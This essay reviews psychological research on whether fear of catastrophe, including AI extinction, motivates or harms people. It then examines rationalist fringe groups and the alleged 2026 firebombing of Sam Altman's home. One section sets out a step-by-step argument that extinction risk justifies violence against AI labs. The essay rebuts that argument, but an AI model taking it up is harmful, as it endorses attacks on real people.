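Nobody seems to have run those experiments on people who fear AI. Soares relies mostly on his own experience when he claims that people can face a grim view of the world without lasting harm and that facing it gives them resolve. Psychological research on health warnings, depression, exams, climate change and nuclear war bears on both claims, though hardly any of it involves people who have worked on a danger for years.

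### Frightening people into action

Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested whether frightening people makes them more likely to follow advice. In a typical experiment, one group reads an alarming leaflet about tetanus that urges them to get vaccinated, while another group reads a milder leaflet or nothing. Psychologists call the alarming version a fear appeal.

In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues pooled 248 comparisons of this kind, with 27,372 participants. On average, the groups differed by 0.29 standard deviations (*d* = 0.29) in favour of the frightening message. A typical person who saw it ended up closer to the recommended attitude, intention or behaviour than about 61% of the comparison group. They found that fear worked better in some circumstances, and they found no kind of message, advice or audience for which it reliably backfired.

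| Comparison | *d* |
|---|---|
| Message says the action works or that people can do it | 0.43 |
| Message says neither | 0.21 |
| Advice to do something once, such as get a vaccination | 0.43 |
| Advice to do something repeatedly, such as exercise | 0.21 |
| Very frightening message against a moderately frightening one | −0.05 |

This gives Soares some support, since alarming facts do influence people on average. But work on AI risk requires constantly repeated action, so the smaller figure for repeated actions is the relevant one. Nearly 80% of the comparisons also measured the result on the same day, and only 27 measured it more than two weeks later, so they provide very little evidence about whether a frightening fact will still motivate a researcher in her sixth year.

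The last row is relevant to Soares's advice to detach the grim-o-meter. If more fear always produced more effort, people who cheered themselves up would get less done. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no sign of this in the 21 comparisons that included at least three levels of fear. However, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so extra fear could still help or hurt somewhat. The experiments also varied how frightening the messages were, and researchers measured how frightened people felt in only 71 of the 248 samples. The results are consistent with Greenberg's view that people should reduce their fear without eliminating it, but they don't show that he is right.

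### Whether anything would help

The communication researcher Kim Witte argues that reassurance about the remedy matters because frightened people consider whether they can do anything to protect themselves. In her theory, if they think they can, they try to control the danger. Otherwise they try to control their fear, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

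Controlling the fear is very close to what Soares calls tolerification. Soares thinks explaining a bad situation away makes people overlook useful actions, but if Witte is right, people do it largely because they already see nothing useful to do. Both could be true of the same person, but Witte's account suggests that telling people to stop making excuses won't help much unless they also learn of something worth doing.

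Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, tested the theory more strictly than most. They included only experiments that varied both the threat and people's confidence in the remedy, and that measured what people did rather than what they intended. In the six experiments that qualified, a greater threat changed behaviour only when confidence was high (*d* = 0.31), and greater confidence changed behaviour only when the threat was high (*d* = 0.71). The second result favours Soares, because people who knew what to do but weren't alarmed had little reason to do it.

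Tannenbaum and colleagues, by contrast, found a small effect even without any statement about the remedy. The two teams may disagree partly because Tannenbaum's included attitudes and intentions as outcomes, and these are easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024), a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved people's attitudes and intentions. But only one of the articles measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that one the frightening message made no difference.

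Confidence in the remedy can mean believing that an action works (response efficacy) or believing that you are able to do it (self-efficacy). Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two in a meta-analysis of 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Frightening messages that said the action works had an average effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for those that didn't mention it. Telling people that they were able to do it made no detectable difference (0.29 against 0.31). However, only one of the experiments varied the two independently, so the contrast depends mostly on comparing different studies.

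This is awkward for anyone trying to motivate people about AI. A tetanus leaflet can truthfully say that the vaccine works, but the accountant with the four-year-old daughter can't learn anything similar about writing to her MP. About 80% of Bigsby and Albarracín's comparisons were about health. The 11 on environmental topics, which are also problems that no reader can solve alone, averaged only 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer. (Tannenbaum and colleagues got 0.24 for a similar category and found no clear differences between topics, so one shouldn't lean on the 0.06 too heavily.)

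A researcher who puts the chance of survival at 1% may still think that her work could double it. It's unclear whether this belief counts as response efficacy, since nobody has tested a message that offers to raise the reader's chances from 1% to 2%. If it doesn't count, Yudkowsky's dignity points may be arithmetically correct but do little to motivate her.

The evidence for never telling people that a plan will probably fail is weak. Bigsby and Albarracín found 17 comparisons in which the frightening message cast doubt on its own remedy, and those messages still had an average effect of 0.23. The alignment researcher who lost motivation after hearing Yudkowsky criticise every plan may have been unusual, or may have been reacting to years of criticism rather than to a single leaflet.

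### Happier with a few illusions

Soares thinks that comforting explanations are bad for motivation. In 1988, the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued something closer to the opposite. They reviewed research suggesting that most mentally healthy people think too well of themselves, overestimate their control over events and expect an unrealistically good future. They argued that these beliefs, which they called positive illusions, help people to be happy, care about others and work productively. Someone who expects to succeed will try harder and give up later, so they may well do better than someone who judges their own chances correctly.

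Randall Colvin and Jack Block objected in 1994 that much of this research hadn't shown that the beliefs were false. A woman who says she drives better than average may be right, and a researcher needs to know how she drives before calling her belief an illusion. The next year, with David Funder, they compared people's descriptions of themselves with what observers and friends thought of them. People who flattered themselves tended to have poorer social skills and to be less well adjusted. This is evidence against the idea that illusions are generally good for people, but it doesn't rule out short-term benefits, such as feeling better before an interview.

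Taylor and Brown's illusions are also mostly about oneself. Someone can believe that humanity will probably die out and still think she is unusually clever and likeable, and that her project has a better chance than everyone else's. Rodriguez is attached to the idea that she might be one of the few people who can make a difference, and she may get some of her energy this way. The dark-world stance threatens this comfort only if people apply it to themselves, as Soares does by asking what he would do if he weren't good enough for his job.

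Soares's claim that tolerification is toxic to motivation is untested, and so is the fear that giving it up would make people miserable, because nobody in this debate has randomly assigned people to give up their illusions and followed them for several years.

### Sadder but not wiser

If illusions keep people happy, unhappy people might see more clearly, an idea psychologists call depressive realism. Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson's 1979 experiments made it famous. On each trial, students chose whether to press a button, and a light then came on or stayed off. In the best-known version, pressing had no effect on the light. When asked how much control they had, the mildly depressed students were better at noticing that they had none, while the others thought they had some.

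This result has more mundane explanations. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* proposes that depressed people press the button less. Suppose the light comes on in three quarters of 40 trials, whether or not anyone presses. A student who presses 36 times sees the light come on after 27 of those presses, and has only four trials in which to learn what happens when she does nothing. A student who presses 20 times also sees the light come on in 15 of the 20 trials when she doesn't press, so she has a much better chance of noticing that she doesn't control it, even if her mood hasn't improved her judgement.

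Another explanation concerns the pauses between trials. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* describes work by Rachel Msetfi and colleagues, who found the original effect only when the pauses were long and the light came on often. During a pause, nobody can press the button and the light stays off. If you count that time, pressing and the light do go together, so the cheerful students were arguably right and the depressed ones had missed some of the evidence.

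The overall effect of depression on accuracy of judgment is tiny, and its direction is in doubt. *Depressive realism* (2012), a meta-analysis of 75 studies with 7,305 participants, found that depressed people were more accurate by 0.07. Both groups were too positive, depressed people by 0.14 and everyone else by 0.29. *Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026), with 33,043 participants, found a difference of 0.09 in the other direction. With gaps this small, the two groups' scores would overlap by about 96%.

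Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, repeated the button experiment with 248 people online and 134 students, who each played 40 rounds. Online, the more depressed participants overestimated their control more, while among the students depression made little difference. Moore told HealthDay (2022) that the results had undermined his belief in depressive realism. On LessWrong, *Moderately more than you wanted to know* summarises an earlier review, which found that the depressive realism effect weakened as the experiments became more like real life.

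Studies of patients with more serious depression also give little reason to expect realism. *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* found no such effect, even when the researchers encouraged patients to ruminate. In *Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010), patients with major depression were less likely to imagine control they didn't have, but they also underestimated control they did have. Someone who always assumes she has no control will be right when she has none, but if she assumes the same when deciding whether to work on AI safety, she may turn down a job in which she could have helped.

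None of this shows whether a high p(doom) is accurate. Yeung and colleagues found that depressed people were more likely to be realistic about complex problems, but also more likely to be wrong about things other than themselves. A forecast about AI is both complex and about something other than the forecaster, so these findings conflict on whether depression would make it more accurate. The button experiments also studied sadness, whereas many people in the rationality community describe fear. Still, people probably shouldn't treat feeling terrible as a sign that they are seeing clearly.

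### Imagining failure before an exam

Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor studied a group who do seem to benefit from expecting the worst. In 1986 they described students who usually did well but went into each new test convinced they would do badly, and who thought through everything that could go wrong. They called this defensive pessimism. In one experiment, they told some students to expect success on a set of puzzles, given their grades. The defensive pessimists who were told this did worse than those who weren't.

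A later experiment by Norem and Shawn Illingworth suggests why. Before a mental arithmetic test, they had some students reflect on how it might go and distracted others. Defensive pessimists did better after reflecting, while optimists did better after being distracted. Picturing possible mistakes gives an anxious person something to prevent, and she can then concentrate on the test, but it only gives new worries to an optimist who wasn't anxious.

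This is probably the best experimental support for Soares's "what if" exercise, which also has people imagine a bad outcome and plan for it. It supports the exercise for people who are already worried, and suggests that others might be better off without it. That would help explain why his readers report such different reactions.

A student also finds out within an hour whether her preparation worked and can stop worrying until the next test, while people who work on existential risk may never find out. When Cantor and Norem followed university students over several years, the defensive pessimists initially kept up with the optimists, but by their third year they had lower grades and more psychological symptoms. The students, all at one selective university, had chosen their own strategies, so the pessimism may not have caused the decline. The study is still a reason to doubt that a strategy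 that helps before an exam will keep helping through a decade of work on existential risk.

### Worry about the climate

Climate change resembles AI risk in that it is large, slow and mostly outside any one person's control. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 from online panels in ten countries. They found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives, and 56% agreed that humanity is doomed. The researchers didn't diagnose anyone, so the 45% could include both a student who occasionally loses an hour's sleep and one who has stopped going to lectures. The survey shows that a grim view of the future is common among young people, but it doesn't show what they do about it.

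More recent studies link anxiety about the environment to action. *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action* (2026) used a British survey and found that concerned people were more likely to be anxious, and that anxious people were more likely to act. Carasso Romano, Sippori and Soroker (2025), in *Examining the relationship between ecological anxiety and pro-environmental behavior*, studied 224 people, most of whom belonged to environmental groups. The more anxious participants did more for the environment, and the link was stronger for collective action, such as campaigning, than for personal habits.

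Members of environmental groups are probably the closest match in this research to people who work on AI risk. But the study measured anxiety and action at the same time, so it can't show which came first. A woman might join a group because her friend did, then become anxious from hearing frightening talks there every week. A survey of members also misses anyone who quit because they got too frightened, so it is weak evidence about whether fear paralyzes people.

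Some parts of climate anxiety are more closely linked to action than others. According to *Adolescents' impairment due to climate anxiety is associated with self-efficacy*, the usual questionnaire, the Climate Anxiety Scale, measures distress, such as nightmares and crying, and impairment, such as being unable to enjoy time with friends or finish schoolwork. It also measures how motivated people are to act. *Climate anxiety, pro-environmental behavior, and perceived barriers in university students* (2026) looked at these parts separately among American students. In its main analysis, only the motivational part predicted environmentally friendly behaviour, though an alternative analysis also found a small link with distress.

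This result fits Soares's view that people should keep the determination and drop the grimness. But it is weaker than it looks, because the motivational part of the scale includes statements about recycling and turning off lights, so the researchers were partly using behaviour to predict behaviour. Even if distress adds nothing today, it may have prompted some people to start acting.

The evidence on hope is equally mixed. The 2026 *Scoping review* of research on climate anxiety in young people found three studies in which hope or a sense of agency was linked to more anxiety, and two in which pessimism or low self-efficacy was. Perhaps people who think they can make a difference follow the problem more closely and so find more to worry about, while people who think they can't are worried by their powerlessness. If so, hope might keep a researcher working without making her calmer.

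### Fear of nuclear war

Research on fear of nuclear war gives the best evidence on whether fear of catastrophe does lasting harm, because one team followed frightened people for several years. Earlier surveys, from the 1980s, questioned people only once. They found that the fear was common among teenagers, especially girls, and several linked it to distress. However, the psychologist Barbara Tizard argued in 1989 that worrying about nuclear war went with good mental health in some respects.

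In *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*, Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues (2004) surveyed students at ten Finnish high schools in the weeks before the Gulf War of 1991. Five years later they gave 626 of them a questionnaire that screens for anxiety, depression and similar problems. Of those who hadn't feared nuclear war in the month before the first survey, 24% scored high enough to suggest a disorder. The figure was 32% for those who had feared it less than once a week, and 42% for those who had feared it at least weekly.

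Some of this gap reflects differences in students' general anxiety and immature ways of coping. After the researchers adjusted for both, students with weekly fear still had roughly twice the odds of a high score (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.2). General anxiety was a stronger predictor, with about four and a half times the odds. The researchers excluded students who had already used mental health services, but they don't report giving the same questionnaire at the start, so some of the frightened students may already have been struggling. They accept that the fear may only have been a sign of an underlying vulnerability.

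Even among the most frightened students, more than half scored in the normal range five years later, so Soares is right that many people can live with this fear. The study doesn't support the stronger claim that the fear is harmless. It also followed teenagers who happened to be afraid, while people who work on AI risk are mostly adults who chose the subject and have colleagues to share it with. They also think about it much more than once a week.

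Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 revived the fear of nuclear war. Hajek, Kretzler and König (2022), in *Fear of war and mental health in Germany*, surveyed 3,091 adults that March and found that those with a greater fear of nuclear war had higher odds of probable depression (odds ratio 1.22). In *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)*, Czech students who feared nuclear war also had more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Both surveys questioned people only once, and depressed people may find the news more frightening. But nearly a quarter of the Czech students had started to prepare, for example by storing food or finding the nearest shelter. This suggests that frightened people do act when they can think of something to do, even if it wouldn't prevent the war.

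### Fear of AI

Research on fear of AI catastrophe has barely begun. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (2026), a review written for psychiatrists, treats existential and catastrophic fear as its own category. It suggests that people who tolerate uncertainty poorly may be more prone to this fear, and that news coverage and warnings from prominent experts may strengthen it. These suggestions are reasonable, but a narrative review doesn't test them. The psychiatric approach also treats the fear mainly as distress to relieve, and doesn't settle how much of it the danger justifies.

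Most of the available data concern worries other than existential risk. *Depression and Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Among Chinese University Students* (2026) surveyed 1,610 students with a standard 21-item scale. Eight items are about learning to use AI, six about losing jobs to it, four about problems such as misuse, and three about unsettling humanlike machines. A student who dreads learning new software could therefore score higher than Ruby.

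Respondents to the 80,000 Hours survey are closer to the population of interest, but they were surveyed only once, with no comparison group. To find out whether the dark-world stance harms people or helps them act, researchers would have to follow newcomers for several years, including those who leave, and record what they got done as well as how they felt. They would also need to ask whether each person could name something that might work, since the experiments on health warnings suggest that this strongly affects what frightened people do.

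## Isolated groups and desperate acts

Most research on fear studies individuals, but people who expect a catastrophe often live and work with others who expect it too. Some critics think the belief is dangerous in such a group even if it's true. They worry that members will isolate themselves, stop caring about ordinary rules, and end up hurting themselves or others.

*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Brennan's article for the magazine *Asterisk*, is the fullest reporting on this. Brennan interviewed ten people associated with various groups on the edges of the rationality community. Brennan belongs to the community and had former partners among the interviewees, which probably made them more candid, though a stranger might have judged them more impartially.

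### Three groups that went wrong

Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of which seem to have done no harm. Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival. Its leader, whom Brennan calls an alleged rapist, taught that everyone was selfish and deceitful. One interviewee thought this teaching did more damage than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs, and took a long time to trust people again.

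Leverage Research was trying to develop a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers used "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass between people, and many gradually came to believe the occult was real. The organisation eventually split into factions that fought one another with rituals. The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists, are linked to six violent deaths.

Hardly any of this is about AI. Brennan thinks the Zizians turned violent because they accepted an obscure version of decision theory that told them to always escalate when threatened. Brennan says this is partly guesswork because the group has no former members to ask. None of the violence in the article was aimed at people building AI, so these groups are weak evidence that expecting extinction makes people violent.

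The belief seems to have done harm less directly, too. Many people in the community want to prevent a catastrophe but lack the skills or health to do so. If you think your depression is stopping you from saving humanity, you may try almost anything to cure it, including all-day conversations about your character. One interviewee remembered tense ten-hour discussions about whether eating the last chip showed that you meant to let your comrades down.

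The leader of Black Lotus exploited similar reasoning. He persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would achieve fantastic things once he stopped being depressed, and that curing him was therefore worth any amount of their time or money.

### Why Mike Blume's house helped him

Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the community. He moved into Benton House, its first group house, and when he didn't want to get up in the morning he told himself that the future of the observable universe depended on his learning to program. He did learn to program, and he became less depressed. He now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health. He doesn't think anyone could live with that mindset forever without burning out.

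Blume was as vulnerable as many people in the groups that failed, and he believed just as strongly in the cause. Brennan thinks the house helped him because its residents did practical things, such as learning to drive, finding jobs, writing essays and helping somebody immigrate. Someone learning to program can see the same day whether the program runs, whereas discussions about whether someone is secretly selfish can continue indefinitely without an answer.

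Leverage offers a slightly better comparison, because its research groups belonged to the same organisation. Groups with an outside goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency, tended to do better than groups whose members spent their time analysing one another. But people already in distress may have preferred the psychology groups, so the kind of work may not explain the whole difference.

Isolation made it harder for members to notice that something was wrong. Leverage gave many researchers their work, housing, meals, therapy and friends, so anyone who left could lose all of these at once. When a follower objected to his behaviour, the leader of Black Lotus consulted several others and sent only someone who agreed with him to talk to the objector. If he asked four people, and each had a 75% chance of siding with the objector, there was still a 68% chance that at least one would side with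 the leader.

Brennan advises people to keep several friends outside the community, and to keep their work, housing and therapy separate. Brennan also advises distrusting long, abstract arguments, especially when the conclusion is that hurting people is fine or that nothing else matters. Some arguments about AI risk come close to the second conclusion. Brennan credits rationalists with being among the first to warn about AI, so the advice is presumably to check such arguments more carefully rather than reject them all.

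One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interesting when things go wrong. Testing this would require counting all the community's group houses and small organisations, including the unremarkable ones, and comparing them with similar groups, such as theatre companies or start-ups. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether half a dozen strange groups is many or few.

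### From a total loss to breaking the rules

Someone who expects extinction might reason like this:

1. If AI kills everyone, the loss is total.
2. So any reduction in the chance of this outweighs any ordinary harm.
3. Breaking an ordinary rule, such as the rule against violence, would reduce the chance.
4. So it's right to break the rule.

People often leave out the third step. In the LessWrong discussion *Why is violence against AI labs a taboo*, one person asked when violence could ever be justified if not to prevent human extinction. Opponents of the community reverse the argument, reasoning that people who say they fear AI but condemn violence must be lying or cowardly. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, thezvi (the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz) collects examples of people telling those who fear AI that they would be bombing data centres if they meant it.

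The second step relies on arithmetic, but nobody can estimate the effect it depends on. With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves eight lives on average, so killing one person to achieve it would seem worthwhile. Nobody can tell whether an effect that small is even good or bad, though, and the calculation has to include equally small harms. An attack might frighten an executive into slowing down, but it might also convince a senator that people who worry about AI are dangerous, which could keep a useful law from passing.

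Many people would reject the second step for the same reason they wouldn't press Soares's button, which risks a stranger's life to raise money for saving others. Soares *would* press it, so he can't rely on that objection alone. He disputes the third step, replying, as thezvi quotes him, that "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones."

Yudkowsky disputes the same step in more detail in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He argues that shutting down one company, one researcher or one country's data centre would hardly change the course of AI, because others would carry on. He thinks only an international treaty restricting the specialised chips that AI needs would work. If he is right, violence achieves nothing useful and makes governments less likely to listen to the people asking for the treaty.

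Yudkowsky also claims that non-violent movements succeed more often. One of his readers, who had reviewed the research, cited a meta-analysis of experiments in which people read news stories about protests. Peaceful protests made people more favourable to the cause (*d* = 0.25), while violent ones made no clear difference (*d* = −0.04, 95% CI −0.19 to 0.12). On this evidence, violent protest loses the benefit of peaceful protest but doesn't clearly turn people against the cause. Another reader objected that violent groups can also succeed by intimidating people, which an experiment with news stories can't measure. That's a fair criticism of the experiments, but stopping AI this way would require intimidating every leading company in several countries at once.

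People who have talked themselves into violence also have good reason to doubt their own judgement. Someone in the LessWrong discussion wrote that people who think their case is an exception "are nearly always wrong". If 100 people are each convinced that they must commit a terrible act for the greater good, and five of them are right, it's better for all 100 to hold back unless each of the five would do at least 19 times as much good as each of the others would do harm. Feeling certain doesn't help anyone work out whether they are one of the five, because all 100 feel certain. Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 essay that evolution has made humans good at finding noble-sounding reasons to seize power, which is a reason to expect such mistakes.

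The risk also grows with the number of people considering the same act, even if most of them judge it correctly. If 20 people each have a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful plan for a helpful one, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will carry it out.

This is a good reason to follow the advice Ruby gave in 2022, when many people in the community had suddenly become much more pessimistic. Ruby told them not to act rashly or unilaterally, and to be patient about helping. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby stands by this advice and adds that desperation to escape an unbearable feeling can push people to act while making them less effective. Ruby recommends that people learn to pause between having the feeling and responding to it, so they have time to ask whether their plan would help.

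Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" also warns readers not to abandon ethics out of desperation. Since he measures dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival, a crime that only shows how much someone cares adds no dignity. But someone who wrongly believes that their crime would double the odds will think it adds one bit of dignity. They need a rule that they keep even when their calculations favor breaking it. Brennan suggests that the community talk more about "ethical injunctions", meaning things, like murder, that you shouldn't do even if you have a really good argument for doing them.

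Governments would have to enforce the treaty Yudkowsky proposes, with airstrikes if necessary, and critics say that this is violence as well. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he agrees that he is calling for force, but says that lawful force is supposed to be predictable and avoidable. A company can read the law and obey it, but nobody can know what would satisfy a stranger with a firebomb. One reader replied that governments can be arbitrary too. That is true, and it is a reason to want better governments, but it doesn't make private attacks more predictable.

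### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at the company's headquarters later that morning. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges that Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at about 3:37 a.m. and set fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly struck the glass doors of the headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt.

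Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that includes firebombs. The first charge carries 5 to 20 years in prison and the second up to 10 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). California also charged him with attempted arson and with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard (Gold, *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home held without bail*, 2026).

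He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, and his lawyer blamed a mental health crisis (Associated Press, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty*, 2026). By July, she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears*, 2026). A judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

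Police found a document on him, according to Villalobos, with a section about "our impending extinction", along with the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. In a January interview with the podcast makers Longview Investigations, he had said that advanced AI would probably end the human race. He named Yudkowsky, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy as people whose arguments had persuaded him.

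When the interviewer asked whether somebody should kill Altman, Moreno-Gama said no, because one person wouldn't achieve much. This is close to Yudkowsky's own objection to violence, but if the charges are true, it didn't stop Moreno-Gama for long. He may have hoped that an attack would inspire others, even if it achieved little by itself. According to the affidavit, the document's writer said that he had to lead by example if he was going to advocate for others to kill.

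It's harder to say whether his belief caused the attack. Psychosis could have turned an ordinary fear of AI into a plan to kill, or he could have planned it while thinking clearly. The interviewer remembered him as earnest and cogent in January. His parents said his mental health problems had started recently, so both accounts could be accurate.

He has few known ties to organised groups. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he joined its public chat server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages, and never had a role or attended an event. In December he wrote there that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026). He also posted on the server of a separate group, Stop AI. Goldman's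 *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. He watched Yudkowsky's videos, which shows that the rationality community's arguments reached him but doesn't make him part of that community.

It is also not certain that he acted alone. In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. She may have had nothing to do with the attack.

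### Whether people should tone down their warnings

Within days, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that "doomers" should take a serious look at what they had helped incite. Others pointed out that AI executives, including Altman, have also said the technology could cause disaster, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026).

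In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, published by Tech Policy Press, Abrams (2026) makes a more careful version of the complaint. She argues that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk and are more willing to support or commit extreme acts. Her examples include Moreno-Gama, the Zizians, the Unabomber and the Islamic State. She wants companies to be open about the dangers of AI but to base what they say on facts instead of fear.

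Abrams's examples are all people who became violent, so they can't show how often apocalyptic beliefs lead to violence. She also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is roughly 100 million adults, almost none of whom have attacked anybody. Abrams emphasises the Zizians' fear of AI, whereas Brennan attributes their violence to their decision theory.

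The usual reply is that a warning should be judged by whether it is true. If an engineer finds that a dam is about to fail, she should tell the people living below it, even if one of them might attack the dam's owner. Telling her to stick to facts doesn't help, because she believes the frightening statement is a fact. Someone who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone is in the same position.

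But the engineer still has no need to call the owner a murderer or publish his home address. thezvi draws the line in about the same place. He defends giving a p(doom), or saying that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence, provided the speaker believes it. He wants people to stop calling AI developers evil or saying that the labs brought violence on themselves, *even if they think it's accurate*. This seems right, since people can understand the danger without the insults.

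Nobody knows how much difference better wording would make. There has been one attack of this kind, by a man whose state of mind is in dispute, and there are no figures on whether people who fear extinction turn violent more often than similar people without that fear. Political violence in general has also become more common, and some anger about AI has nothing to do with extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. The councillor found a note reading "No data centers" under his doormat.

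Even a tiny rate of violence can matter when enough people share a belief. If 20 million people feared extinction and one in ten million of them attacked somebody each year, there would be two attacks a year. Agustín Covarrubias helps run an organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk. He told the Washington Post (in a report reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer) that he doesn't think it's appropriate to blame the AI safety community, but that preventing radicalisation has to be an active, continuing effort.

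PauseAI argues that peaceful movements help with this, because the real danger comes from desperate people who have nobody around them urging restraint. The group has an interest in saying so, but its argument fits what Brennan found about isolation. Moreno-Gama's case also shows how little an open chat server can do, since banning him wouldn't have given him anyone to talk to. A moderator had warned him by December, and before the January interview he told a reporter that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to the man charged with murdering a health insurance executive.
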